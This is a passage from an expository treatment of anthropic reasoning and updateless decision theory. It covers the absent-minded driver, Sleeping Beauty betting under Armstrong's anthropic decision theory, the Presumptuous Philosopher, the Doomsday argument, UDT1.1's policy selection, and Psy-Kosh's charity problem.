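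If he expects to continue with probability q at the other exit, his credence that he is at the first exit is 1/(1 + q), and his credence that he is at the second is q/(1 + q).

- Leaving now is worth 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, so its expected payoff is 4q/(1 + q).
- Continuing now is worth q + 4(1 − q) at the first exit and 1 at the second, so its expected payoff is (4 − 2q)/(1 + q).

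Continuing is better if q is below 2/3, and leaving is better if q is above it. The two acts are equally good only at q = 2/3, where each is worth 1.6. He then has no reason to depart from what he expects of himself elsewhere, so he may as well toss the coin as planned. Aumann and colleagues call a choice that passes this test action-optimal.

Piccione and Rubinstein include the same test in their first paper and prove that an optimal plan always passes it, provided the driver's credences match how often he reaches each exit. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* gives a counterexample for more general kinds of ignorance, where the agent's information does not divide the decision points into separate groups. In other problems, an inferior policy can also pass the test, because no single change improves it. Aumann and colleagues reply that an absent-minded agent can coordinate its choices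 only at the planning stage.

The driver's valuation of his journey does change, from 4/3 in the bar to 8/5 at an exit. *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), a companion note by the same three economists, gives an example in which such a change is correct. At each exit, a passenger can buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car goes past both exits. The car continues with probability 1/2 each time. Beforehand, a ticket is worth only $25. At an exit, the passenger's credence in going past both is 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, so a ticket is worth about $33. Buying one at every exit makes an average of $5 per journey, because the passenger buys two tickets on every winning journey. The higher valuation is a good guide to bets offered separately at each exit, but the driver has only one journey to value when he chooses p. In *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003), Rabinowicz also accepts that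 the driver's evaluation changes and concludes that any danger of his abandoning the plan is only apparent.

If the driver cannot randomise, action-optimality rules out both leaving and continuing, although continuing is plainly the better plan. If he expects to continue at the other exit, leaving is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1, so he should leave. If he expects to leave at the other exit, he must be at the first one, and continuing will take him home, so he should continue. Aumann and colleagues considered this case uninteresting. Piccione and Rubinstein disagreed, arguing that rationality is about choosing from whatever options an agent has, and a driver may have no coin.

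Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, makes a related complaint: the test picks out 2/3 but does not rank the other coins, so it cannot tell a driver what a fair coin is worth. He also wonders how the driver can be confident of using 2/3 at the other exit. If he is confident, every choice is worth 1.6 to him, and he has no particular reason to choose 2/3 here or there. The driver can remember or recompute the plan, of course, but then the plan is doing the work. (A further objection in Schwarz's draft fails. It holds that no choice passes the test if leaving at the first exit also pays 1. In that case the planned payoff is greatest at p = 1/2, and the driver is indifferent at q = 1/2 as well.)

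The more basic disagreement is over the first premise. Aumann and colleagues thought the driver would need wizardry to control his choice at the other exit. Piccione and Rubinstein asked what "mysterious psychic process" would make him treat a change of mind as a single event rather than as evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances. They found both ways of reasoning appealing but neither universally valid, and did not claim to have resolved the paradox.

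Itzhak Gilboa's version of the problem assigns the driver's choices to two separate agents. They share his payoffs, chance decides which of them acts first, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. In the only equilibrium where both behave alike, each continues with probability 2/3. But Piccione and Rubinstein note another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its average payoff is 2, which the real driver cannot achieve because he cannot act as one agent at the first exit and as the other at the second.

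### One program for both exits

Dai's world-program format represents the driver as a single algorithm, S, that answers at both exits. At the first exit, the program calls S with a random string. If S returns "exit", the payoff is 0. Otherwise, the program calls S again with a new random string, and the payoff is 4 if S returns "exit" and 1 if it does not. The average payoff over all pairs of strings is highest if S returns "exit" for one-third of the possible strings. S has to choose one rule for all the strings because the two calls will usually receive different ones.

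If the driver cannot randomise, there are no strings and both calls to S have the same input. S then compares a payoff of 0 for "exit" with 1 for "continue", and returns "continue". Action-optimality does not yield a recommendation in this case.

A common complaint about this solution is that it never uses the probability of being at the first exit. That probability seems relevant because the driver would continue if he knew he was at the first exit and leave if he knew he was at the second. But no policy open to him can treat the exits differently. The probability, 1/(1 + p), also depends on p, so he has to settle on a policy before he can calculate it. He can then use it to price tickets like the passenger's. These points do not answer someone who thinks an act is rational only if the agent's present beliefs about its situation support it, because updateless decision theory gives the driver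 the right p, 2/3, without showing that his beliefs support choosing it.

Piccione and Rubinstein's reply illustrates the difference with a test. Suppose the driver runs a program to compute his policy at each exit. He can then type Y to carry out its answer, or N to replace it with a program that continues with some other probability, p*, at this exit and any later one. If the answer is to continue with probability 2/3, and he assumes that he typed Y at any earlier exit, N has the higher expected utility for some values of p*. With p* = 1/3, for instance, N gives 1.8 and Y gives 1.6. Only the policy of continuing with probability 4/9 never gives him a reason to type N.

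An updateless agent treats typing N as a policy. An agent that types N whenever it sees this offer will type it at the first exit, so it uses p* for the whole journey and receives V(p*) on average. Because V(p*) is never more than 4/3, the updateless agent types Y.

### Matching the plan with halfer credences

Schwarz looks for credences that make the driver's reasoning on the road agree with his earlier plan. The 0.53 answer combines the thirder's credences with EDT, under which the present choice is evidence about what happens at the other exit. Schwarz keeps EDT but uses the halfer's credences instead.

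A halfer who reaches an exit still gives each whole journey its ordinary probability: 1 − p for the one ending in the disastrous area, p(1 − p) for home and p² for the motel. If a journey includes two exits, the halfer divides its probability equally between them, so the credence in being at the first exit is 1 − p/2. The payoffs depend only on where the journey ends, so for every p the expected payoff is V(p), as it was in the bar. The driver therefore chooses p = 2/3 and expects a payoff of 4/3.

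To get this agreement, the halfer driver must accept an odd credence. Conditional on being at the first exit, his credence that he will continue is p/(2 − p), not p. If a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet will decide whether he continues, this credence is 1/3. Lewis accepted the same oddity for Sleeping Beauty on Monday.

Piccione and Rubinstein also show how a bookmaker could exploit halfer credences. A fair coin decides whether an agent will make one stop or two, and the stops are indistinguishable. At every stop, the bookmaker offers a bet that wins $1.10 if the journey has one stop and loses $1 if it has two. A halfer has a credence of 1/2 in each kind of journey and accepts at every stop, so he wins $1.10 on each one-stop journey and loses $2 on each two-stop journey. Schwarz's driver can avoid this because he follows EDT. He treats accepting at one stop as a sign that he accepts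 at both, so he counts the loss as $2 and declines.

Halfer credences lead to the planned answer only if the driver also accepts EDT. Schwarz's blog post *Absentmindedness and persistent instability* combines them with causal reasoning instead, in a case where getting home is worth 1 and the other destinations 0. The best plan is to toss a fair coin, which gets the driver home a quarter of the time. But a driver who believes he is using a fair coin now expects more from continuing than from leaving. By Schwarz's formula the expected payoffs are 3/8 and 1/4, although the post gives 1/2 for continuing. Once he decides to continue, leaving looks better, and no coin is stable.

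### Accepting the difference

Someone could also keep 0.53 and deny that the driver should agree with his earlier plan, on the grounds that reaching an exit gives him new information. Suppose we divide the evening into two periods and pair each with the three possible destinations, which makes six positions. Within each journey, the two periods are equally likely. When the driver reaches an exit, he can rule out one position, the second period of a journey that has already ended in the disastrous area. Rescaling the remaining probabilities gives credences of 2p²/(1 + p) for the motel and 2p(1 − p)/(1 + p) for home. The expected payoff is again (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest when p is about 0.53.

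A betting argument supports these credences. Suppose a bookmaker offers the driver one bet in the bar on whether he will avoid the disastrous area, and another at each exit. If the driver judges each bet separately, he avoids a guaranteed loss only if his odds of avoiding the area double when he reaches an exit, and eliminating the sixth position doubles them exactly.

But the betting argument assumes that the driver controls only the bet in front of him, whereas the argument for 0.53 assumes that his choice of p applies at both exits. If he controls only the present exit, the same credences lead to the action-optimal answer of 2/3. The bets therefore support a credence about where he is, but not 0.53 as a policy. A driver who uses 0.53 also earns about 0.06 less per journey than he would by following his plan, and he can foresee this in the bar. He would want to bind himself to 2/3 before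 setting out, if he could, but would regret having done so at every exit.

Another way to restore agreement is to change what absent-mindedness means. Suppose the driver sometimes fails to notice an exit and drives past it. Before setting out, he assigns probabilities to missing neither exit, only the first, only the second, or both. A plan to leave gets him home only if he misses the first exit and notices the second. If he misses both, he reaches the motel whatever he planned, so ruling out this case when he sees an exit doesn't change which plan is better. His choice also doesn't affect which of the four cases he is in, as standard decision theory requires. But this is a different problem, because the original driver notices every exit he reaches and just can't tell which one it is.

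## Deciding whose gains count

The absent-minded driver receives one payoff per journey, so there is no question of how to combine gains that go to different instances. That question arises for Sleeping Beauty when someone offers her a bet at every waking. Armstrong analyses such bets with what he calls anthropic decision theory, the anthropic version of UDT. The theory does not use her credence on waking. It relies only on things that halfers and thirders agree about: the chance of tails, the fact that the wakings are identical, Beauty's preferences, and how to maximise expected utility when there are no duplicates.

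### The price of a coupon

Each time Beauty wakes, a machine offers to sell her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. (Armstrong makes the seller a machine because an altruist would otherwise have to count the seller's losses too.) Her utility is linear in money. What is the most she should pay?

Suppose she buys each coupon for £x. After heads, she buys one coupon and loses £x. After tails, she buys two and makes £(1 − x) on each. She cannot tell the wakings apart, so she will buy at all of them or at none.

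The answer depends on what she wants. Suppose first that she is devoted to an impersonal cause, such as making paperclips, and puts all her winnings into it. The cause benefits equally from money earned on either day, so a policy of buying is worth

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

which is positive if x is below 2/3. She should pay up to £2/3. A Beauty who wants to maximise the sum of everyone's welfare should pay the same, because after tails there are two wakings that each enjoy a gain of 1 − x. So should a Beauty who cares nothing for other people but adds up the welfare of all her own wakings.

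Now suppose that she cares about the average welfare of her wakings. Two gains of 1 − x have an average of 1 − x, so tails no longer counts double. Buying is worth

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x,

and she should pay at most £1/2. Averaging over one woman's wakings may sound artificial, but it can arise naturally. If she takes her winnings in chocolate, eats it at once, and cares only about remembering it a week later, the second tails waking adds nothing, because the drug leaves her with only one memory.

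These are the prices to expect from a thirder and a halfer who bet according to their credences in tails. Armstrong calls the two behaviours "SIA-like" and "SSA-like", but he does not attribute either credence to Beauty.

An averaging Beauty may also care about people outside the experiment. If there are Ω of them, the population is 1 + Ω after heads and 2 + Ω after tails. Buying changes average welfare by −x/(1 + Ω) after heads and by 2(1 − x)/(2 + Ω) after tails. These balance when

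x = 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω).

| Outsiders she cares about | Highest price |
|---|---|
| 0 | £0.50 |
| 1 | £0.57 |
| 2 | £0.60 |
| 10 | £0.65 |
| 100 | £0.66 |

As the number of outsiders grows, the price approaches £2/3. Armstrong compares this to the way SSA's answers approach SIA's as the reference class grows. The price in pounds exactly equals the credence in tails that SSA gives when the reference class contains the wakings and the outsiders. With two outsiders, for example, the price is £0.60, and Bostrom's class with two extra observer-moments in each universe gave tails a credence of 3/5.

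Beauty must therefore now choose whom to average over instead of choosing a reference class. This is some progress, since she can at least say whom she cares about. But if she averages over everyone, the price she will pay for a bet on a coin still depends, oddly, on how many strangers live in distant galaxies. Armstrong treats this as a difficulty for average utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise average welfare.

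### Three principles

Beauty can do these calculations on Sunday, but she also needs a reason to follow them when she wakes. Armstrong's first principle, anthropic diachronic consistency, is that an agent can commit itself to a later decision unless its later self will have forgotten the commitment or will have different preferences. It could leave money in escrow, rewrite its own decision procedure, or simply resolve to be consistent. Outsiders can exploit an agent whose preferences change predictably by selling it something and buying it back for less. Beauty can commit herself on Sunday for both days, but she cannot commit herself on Monday for Tuesday, because the drug will make her forget.

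This excludes some combinations of credence and decision theory. If Beauty follows EDT, uses SIA and adds up her gains, she will pay up to £0.80 when she wakes. At a price of £0.75 she would lose 12.5p per experiment on average, so on Sunday she would want to stop herself from buying.

In Bostrom's Incubator, nobody exists beforehand to make a commitment. Armstrong's second principle, that outside details are irrelevant, covers this case. If identical agents face identical choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, they should decide alike however the situation came about. The people the incubator creates should therefore pay what they would have paid if they were copies of an earlier Beauty. To argue for the principle, Armstrong imagines giving Beauty another drug, which erases her memories from before Monday but leaves her preferences and her knowledge of the problem intact.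 Someone then offers to restore those memories for a fee while she decides about the coupon. It seems she should refuse, since nothing she remembered would affect her decision.

The third principle is that inside details are irrelevant too. Agents should make the same decisions in two situations if the setup and the possible linked decisions are the same, and each agent gets the same utility from each linked decision. Armstrong calls the decisions of identical instances linked because one cannot buy while the other refuses. Only selfish instances need this principle, because they have no shared goal that an earlier commitment could serve.

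A causal decision theorist might object that ruling out the mixed outcomes builds in evidential reasoning from the start. Armstrong replies that any agent would want others, including its own future copies, to follow the principle, so selfish agents can think of it as a deal that benefits them all. This defence is weaker than the ones he gives for the other two principles, because a causal decision theorist can want everyone else to keep the deal and still see no reason to keep it themselves.

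All three principles are for identical instances, and Armstrong extends the theory to agents that differ by letting them adopt links between their decisions.

### Two kinds of selfishness

Identical instances can want different things. Armstrong's example is two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but live in countries at war with each other. Such preferences are indexical, since they depend on what a word like "my" refers to. If each instance of a selfish Beauty wants everything for herself, the two tails instances disagree about which outcome is better.

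Selfishness is harder to define than altruism when agents have duplicates. Even a selfish agent must care about its immediate future self, or it would have no reason to decide anything, but it is unclear who else counts as that self. Armstrong gives the names Sleeping Beauty and Snow White to the two people the incubator might create. They are identical apart from their names. If the coin lands heads, the incubator creates only one of them, with equal chances for each, and if it lands tails, it creates both.

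A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty cares only about Sleeping Beauty, so nothing matters to her if only Snow White exists. A psychologically selfish Sleeping Beauty also ignores Snow White when both exist, but after heads, when only one of them exists, she cares about that woman, whichever she is, because she has the same mind. A psychologically selfish person would happily use a teleporter that destroyed her body and built an exact copy elsewhere, whereas a physically selfish person might refuse.

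The next table shows the value Sleeping Beauty places on each result if everyone buys the coupon at £x. The first three rows follow Armstrong, and the last two give the calculated expected value and highest price.

| Universe | Weight | Sum of welfare | Average welfare | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
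| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Expected value | | 1 − 3x/2 | 1/2 − x | 1/2 − 3x/4 | 1/2 − x |
| Highest price | | £2/3 | £1/2 | £2/3 | £1/2 |

The columns for average welfare and psychological selfishness are the same, so by the third principle a Beauty with either motive will pay up to £1/2. A physically selfish Beauty's expected value is half that of a Beauty who sums welfare, but this changes the price she will pay only if she has mixed motives. A Beauty who weighs psychological selfishness and the sum of welfare equally will pay up to £0.60. If physical selfishness replaces the sum, the limit falls to about £0.57.

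Wei Dai found a further difficulty. Suppose that whoever is in Room 1 can buy a ticket that pays £1 on heads. After heads, Room 1 holds the only person. After tails, a psychologically selfish Beauty has an even chance of being the person in Room 1. Before she knows her room, a policy of buying the ticket there is worth

1/2 × (1 − x) + 1/2 × 1/2 × (−x) = 1/2 − 3x/4,

so she would commit to paying up to £2/3. Once she learns that she is in Room 1, she is certain to bear the loss after tails, and her limit drops to £1/2. Armstrong's answer was that the news changes her preferences as well as her information. She used to care equally about the occupants of both tails rooms, since she might have been either, and now she cares only about one. The first principle does not apply when preferences change, so a trader might still exploit her. A physically selfish Beauty avoids this problem, because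 her limit is £1/2 both before and after she learns her room.

UDT cannot use selfish preferences as they stand, because its utility function applies to complete execution histories, and nothing in a history marks any instance of the agent as "me". Dai pointed out that an agent must first convert a wish such as "give me the chocolate bar" into a wish that a person fitting a certain description should have it. He did not know how to do this, and wondered whether selfish preferences are legitimate once copying is possible.

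### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom objects to SIA with the Presumptuous Philosopher, who dismisses the physicists' experiment because theory T2 implies a trillion times as many observers as T1. In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković regard the case as close to a refutation of SIA.

Ken Olum accepted that the philosopher would be right if the theories started out equally probable, but suggested that perhaps they should not. If a stranger promises you ten dollars tomorrow for one dollar today, you will probably refuse, and you will still refuse if the stranger promises ten million, so you must think that the chance of payment falls at least as fast as the promised sum grows. Similarly, the probability of a theory might fall in proportion to the size of the universe it describes, which would cancel the effect of SIA. Bostrom and Ćirković reply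 that simplicity in science means having few independent assumptions, not a small amount of matter, and that cosmologists have no preference for small universes.

Bostrom and Ćirković also offer a sequel that Olum's proposal does not cover. Theories T3 and T4 describe universes of the same size, but observers are a trillion times denser under T4. The philosopher bets on an experiment, standing to win $1,000 if it favours T4 and to lose $10,000 if it favours T3. The result favours T3 but has a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, so he still considers T4 about a million times more probable and makes the same bet on a repeat of the experiment. They think he is making a fool of himself.

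A UDT agent might do the same. Suppose there are a trillion times as many such philosophers under T4, and our philosopher wants to maximise their total winnings. Under T3, nearly all of them see the first result go against them, and each who bets again loses $10,000. Under T4, only one in a million sees that result, but that is still a million for every one under T3, and each who bets again wins $1,000. The two theories have equal weight, so the policy of betting again gains $1 billion for every $10,000 it loses. If he cares about their average winnings, he will refuse even the first bet, which is worth 1/2 × $1,000 − 1/2 × $10,000 = −$4,500.

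UDT therefore allows the behaviour that Bostrom and Ćirković find absurd, but gives a different reason for it. The philosopher who sums gains does not have to be confident that T4 is true. He can accept an even chance that he and everyone like him will lose their money, because many more of them will win if T4 is true than will lose if it is false. Whether this is less foolish depends on whether one thinks that gains to so many distant strangers should add up.

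Armstrong points out that the number of philosophers has to grow with the number of observers for SIA to favour the larger universe. If each universe contained exactly one presumptuous philosopher, an observer would be more likely to exist in the larger universe but less likely to be the philosopher, and the two effects would cancel. Armstrong's version has one philosopher in the smaller universe and a trillion trillion in the larger. A philosopher who sums everyone's welfare will accept odds of a trillion trillion to one that he is in the larger universe. According to Armstrong, a selfish philosopher will bet only at even odds, since he does not care what the others win, and there is no paradox.

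The answer for the selfish philosopher assumes psychological selfishness. Suppose the larger universe has N philosophers and the smaller has one, who is equally likely to be any of the N. A bet wins g in the larger universe and loses l in the smaller. To a psychologically selfish philosopher it is worth g/2 − l/2, so he needs at least even odds. But a physically selfish philosopher has a 1/N chance of being the one who exists in the smaller universe. To him the bet is worth g/2 − l/(2N), so he will give odds of up to N to one, like the philosopher who sums. Armstrong's results for Beauty imply this, since he lists physical selfishness as SIA-like.

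In Dai's version of the story, skipping the experiment saves a dollar for about a trillion people for every person it kills, so an agent who sums over instances may skip it. An agent who averages over them compares one dollar with one life and runs the experiment. Dai compared this to Yudkowsky's question of whether it is worse for one person to be tortured or for a vast number of people to each get a speck of dust in the eye. Anyone who denies that enough dust specks could outweigh torture has a similar reason to run the experiment.

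Dai later described a bet between T1 and T2 as a transfer of wealth from one set of universes to the other. Most people have some sympathy for both sums and averages, and different examples bring out one or the other. In Dai's view, this would explain why SIA seems right in some puzzles and absurd in others.

### The Doomsday argument

Averaging also has a strange consequence in the Doomsday argument, which Brandon Carter originated and John Leslie developed. The argument uses our birth rank, or position in the sequence of all humans, to predict how long humanity will last. Bostrom and Ćirković put a present-day person's rank at about 70 billion. Suppose that the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that you thought the two equally probable before considering your rank. Under SSA, with all humans as the reference class, the chance of having any particular rank is one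 divided by the total. Your rank is therefore 1,000 times as probable if the total is 200 billion, and your credence in that total should rise from 1/2 to 1000/1001.

SIA cancels this exactly, because it first makes the larger total 1,000 times more probable. Bostrom and Ćirković reject SIA, and this reply with it. They argue that the Doomsday argument is inconclusive because it depends on assumptions about the reference class that one can reject. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), for example, gives a birth rank of about 50 billion but notes that the number depends on which prehistoric people count as human. One can also run the argument for *Homo sapiens* and for the whole genus *Homo* at the same time.

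Armstrong turns the argument into a choice between two coupons, one that pays £1 if event X happens and one that pays £1 if event Y happens. The events are independent, and each has probability p. X ensures that humanity survives. The total population will be Ω if X happens and a smaller number, ω, if it does not. The agent choosing between the coupons cares about average welfare.

Let p = 1/2, and let the surviving population be ten times larger, so that ω = 1 and Ω = 10 in suitable units.

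- The coupon on X pays only when humanity survives, so each payment is divided among 10 units of people. It is worth 1/2 × 1/10 = 0.05.
- The coupon on Y is equally likely to pay with either population. It is worth 1/2 × (1/2 × 1/10 + 1/2 × 1) = 0.275.

The agent values the coupon on Y 5.5 times as highly because a pound raises average welfare more when there are fewer people. Both coupons are equally likely to pay, since the calculation uses a survival probability of 1/2 throughout, but an observer might wrongly infer from the valuations that the agent expects humanity to die out. An agent who sums welfare values both coupons at 0.5. So does a selfish person who knows her own birth rank, since a pound is worth the same to her whatever the eventual population.

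Armstrong concludes that there is no reason to fear extinction more than the ordinary probabilities imply. The coupons show only that an agent can bet as if doom were near without believing it, not that the belief would be mistaken. A defender of the Doomsday argument would say that the agent should have lowered the probability of X below 1/2 after considering its birth rank, before valuing either coupon. Answering this objection requires a reason not to update that way.

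### Are the problems really ethical?

Dai's claim that UDT turns anthropic problems into ethical ones fits the coupon results well. The coin, its weights and the wakings are the same for every Beauty, and they pay different prices only because their preferences differ. Dai saw three possible responses. People with firm intuitions about evidence and weak ones about morality can adjust their morality to fit, and people with the opposite intuitions can adjust their views on evidence. The third is to insist that belief should not depend so closely on morality, and reject the approach. Dai had wavered between the first two.

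Betting arguments for SIA, such as those of Christopher Hitchcock and Rachael Briggs, also depend on values. They aim to show that a halfer will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Armstrong objects that they rest on implicit assumptions about how much the instances value each other. Adding the losses from different wakings makes sense if Beauty sums the instances' gains, but not if she averages them, because then she isn't trying to protect the total.

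Adlam reaches a similar view without UDT by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty about location. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is has only superficial self-locating uncertainty. The person wakes at just one time in each possible world, and biology determines which, so there are facts for the credence to reflect. Self-locating uncertainty is pure when all the candidate positions are in the same world. In another of Elga's examples, Dr Evil learns that someone has made an exact duplicate of him, and he cannot tell whether he is the original. No physical process placed him in one body or the other, and there is no fact beyond those about the original and the duplicate for his credence to reflect.

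Adlam argues that when people bet under pure uncertainty, their credences simply encode their practical goals. Bostrom defended a credence of 90% in his dungeon example by noting that if all the prisoners bet accordingly, 90% of them will win. That is a good reason to bet this way if a prisoner wants as many prisoners as possible to win, but it does not show that a prisoner with other goals must do the same.

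This supports only part of Dai's claim. Adlam's argument is about credence within a single world, not credence over whole worlds, and the paper largely sets aside mixed cases like Sleeping Beauty. The coupon calculations also depend on judgements that aren't ethical. Two Beauties with the same values who disagree about whether the coin is fair will pay different prices, and one of them may be wrong about the coin. The assumption that the wakings will all decide alike is not a value judgement either.

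### What an instance should expect

Most people about to be copied would want to know what they will experience next, and a list of the trades they would accept does not seem to tell them. The LessWrong post *Subjective anticipation as a decision process* proposes asking instead how many chocolate bars a possible future self would have to receive for you to give up one now. The post admits that this does not solve the problem but argues that it shows where the problem lies, because anticipation is "encoded in the utility function".

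A commenter objected that UDT "mostly pushes the problem under the rug". People normally have preferences about their own futures, such as wanting a high chance of chocolate. UDT requires preferences about the entire universe, including whether an additional copy with slightly worse chocolate makes things better or worse. The commenter thought that some of these questions must have definite answers, because someone who goes through many rounds of copying will remember how often each result occurred, and those frequencies ought to depend on something. The commenter asked whether they would depend on the algorithms running in our brains or on the thickness of the silicon wafers in the computers that run the copies.

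Another participant replied that an outside observer can already say which copies will remember which frequencies, and asked what experiment could reveal anything more. Dai gave an example in which remembered frequencies are a poor guide. In each round, a person called A has two copies made, B and C. All three guess whether they are A and then learn the answer. A successor of each one who guessed correctly gets a cake. Everyone except A is then deleted, and A goes on to the next round, so the survivor remembers having been A every time. But if all three always guess "not A", two cakes are eaten in each round, compared with one if they always guess "A".

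The original commenter called this cheating, because it kills the observers who would have remembered something else. If someone tosses a coin repeatedly, shows you each result and kills you if it lands heads, any survivor remembers only tails, yet before each toss it seems right to expect a 50% chance of heads. The objection has some force, because only one of the three people who learn their label in each round learns that he is A, so someone with an expectation of 1/3 would also guess "not A". The example shows that one should not rely on the memories of survivors, but it leaves open whether there is a correct expectation. It also doesn't distinguish summing from averaging, since three people guess in every round whatever they say.

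A more constructive reply, *UDT can learn anthropic probabilities*, describes an agent that seems to learn from experience whether SSA or SIA is right. Suppose the odds are 1 to 10 that an event tomorrow will leave 100 copies of you. Otherwise, there will still be one. You can bet on the event, and each copy gets a dollar if it happens, or bet against it, and you get a dollar if it does not. Under SIA, the odds that you will find that the event happened are 100 × 1 to 1 × 10, or 10 to 1 in favour. Under SSA, they remain 10 to 1 against. Everyone keeps their memories and plays again, so there are soon many players with different histories.

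Suppose the agent values each final copy by the average of the weights that SSA and SIA would give it. Its instances will then act as if they favor one rule or the other, depending on the copying they remember. An instance that remembers copying in five rounds and no copying in three has descendants that count for much more under SIA than under SSA. Its next choice therefore matters mainly through SIA's share of the weights, so it bets on being copied again. An instance that remembers mostly rounds without copying bets against it. Each behaves as if it had started out unsure which rule was correct and then updated on its experience.

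The post's author hoped that evidence from humanity's past might settle the question in the same way, but acknowledged that one cannot say from a neutral standpoint what the agent has learned. If many people played, most of the players at the end would favour SIA, while most descendants of most of the original players would favour SSA. Armstrong was unsure whether the result was deep. He pointed out that other ways of valuing the copies could make an agent appear to follow almost any rule, including one that violates Bayesian updating. For example, an agent might value money its copies receive after the tosses heads, tails, heads, but not money they receive after one more toss. The apparent learning comes from how much the agent decided to care about each copy before the first round, and nothing it observes later can show that it should have cared about them differently.

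## Coordinating instances that observe different things

Beauty's wakings feel exactly alike, so her policy is a single answer that every instance gives. Instances that observe different things can give different answers, and in some problems they do better when their answers differ. In 2010, Dai found that the original version of UDT can fail in such a problem.

### Choosing the whole map

Omega copies you and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy chooses A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike.

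The original procedure deals with one input at a time. On the input "1", S has to estimate what would happen if it returned A, which depends on what it returns on the input "2". If S assumes that the two outputs will be the same, A and B both lead to $0. If it assumes that they will differ, A and B both lead to $10, so S may as well return A. But the copy with the number 2 reasons the same way and also returns A.

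In Dai's correction, UDT1.1, S chooses a map from inputs to outputs before it looks at its own input. It lists every possible map, works out what would happen if it followed each one, and picks the best. It then returns the output that map gives for its input. There are four maps here, and the two that give the copies different letters tie for best. The copies run the same code, so they break the tie in the same way. If they choose the map that gives A for 1 and B for 2, the copy that sees 1 returns A, the copy that sees 2 returns B, and both get paid.

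McAllister writes the corrected version with a map f in place of the separate input and output. M(f, E) is the probability that the world-programs would have the execution histories E = ⟨E1, E2, …⟩ if the algorithm implemented f. The expected utility of the map is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over all the combinations of histories. The algorithm finds the map f* with the highest expected utility, and on receiving X it returns f*(X). Since X does not appear in the formula, an agent that remembers f* never needs to calculate an expected utility again.

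One defense of the original version is to give S a suitable mathematical intuition subroutine. On input "1", the subroutine would predict that A leads to the prize and B does not, and on input "2" it would predict the reverse. An agent built this way wins without the correction. When someone proposed this, a critic called it cheating, because whoever writes the subroutine has already chosen the policy and encoded it in the probabilities. The critic has a point, since the original formalism permits the right answer but its procedure doesn't find it.

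The difficulty is older than UDT. Dai (2002), in *SSA and game theory*, imagined two copies who each choose option 1 or 2 without knowing which copy they are. One copy's choice wins their original a good television (option 1) or a worse one (option 2), and the other's wins a stereo (option 1) or a good television (option 2). The original prefers either television to a stereo, so option 2 looks better to a copy who considers one prize at a time. But if both choose option 2, the original gets two televisions and would rather have a television and a stereo. Dai concluded that the copies are playing a game with each other even though they want the same things. If each expects the other to choose option 1, neither has a reason to switch. Depending on the exact values, the same can be true of option 2, in which case they also need to coordinate on the better option.

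UDT1.1 coordinates instances that share their code and preferences. Dai pointed out in 2010 that other agents may not be able to use it. If Omega labels two different programs with a spade and a club instead of numbers, neither program can be sure that the other puts the symbols in the same order. Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory* lets different agents adopt "self-confirming linkings", which come true if the agents believe in them, but the agents would still have to arrive at the same linking.

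### Green rooms and red rooms

Yudkowsky had described a more troubling case in 2009. An unknown binary digit of pi serves as a coin. If it is 1, Yudkowsky creates 18 copies of you in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. If it is 0, he creates 2 in green rooms and 18 in red. He then asks every copy in a green room whether to give $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room, and he does so if they all say yes. You care about all the copies equally.

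Saying yes in green rooms yields 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = $12 after heads and 2 × $1 − 18 × $3 = −$52 after tails. The plan's expected value is 1/2 × $12 − 1/2 × $52 = −$20, so you would want your copies to refuse.

Now you wake in a green room. Nine-tenths of the copies in green rooms are there because the coin landed heads, so your credence in heads rises to 9/10. If your copies will all answer as you do, saying yes now seems to be worth 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = +$5.60.

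The disagreement between SSA and SIA does not cause the reversal. Both universes contain 20 copies, so both rules give heads a probability of 9/10 after the update if the reference class includes all the copies. Double halving leaves heads at 1/2, because both universes contain green rooms. Yudkowsky first suspected that the copies' concern for each other caused the reversal, but he found that it also occurs with an agent that only wants paperclips. If a unanimous yes creates one paperclip after heads and destroys three after tails, the plan to say yes has an expected value of −1 paperclip before the update and +0.6 after it.

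Yudkowsky took this as evidence that an agent able to rewrite itself would stop updating on anthropic evidence. He was uneasy about the conclusion because people also use anthropic reasoning to deny that they are Boltzmann brains, observers that form briefly by chance out of disordered matter.

### The same reversal without copies

Psy-Kosh noticed that the copies are unnecessary. Twenty ordinary people can agree on a plan and then each draw a marble from a bucket, which holds either 18 green and 2 red or the reverse. If those with green marbles face Yudkowsky's question, all the numbers stay the same. An argument against updating on the colour of one's room would also apply to the colour of one's marble.

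*Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* restates the puzzle with ten people who want to help African children. The organiser puts them in separate rooms and tosses a fair coin. After heads, one person chosen at random is a "decider", and after tails, nine are. Each person learns only their own status, and the deciders say yes or no. The donation to charity depends on their answers:

- If every decider says yes, it is $1,000 after tails and $100 after heads.
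- If every decider says no, it is $700 either way.
- If they disagree, it is nothing.

Beforehand, a plan to say yes is worth 1/2 × $1,000 + 1/2 × $100 = $550, so the group should plan to say no and collect $700. But someone who learns that they are a decider should now be 90% confident of tails, so yes appears to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, more than the $700 from saying no. The question in the post is which answer is correct. Anyone who prefers the first answer because UDT recommends it must also explain what is wrong with the second calculation.

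### Finding the error

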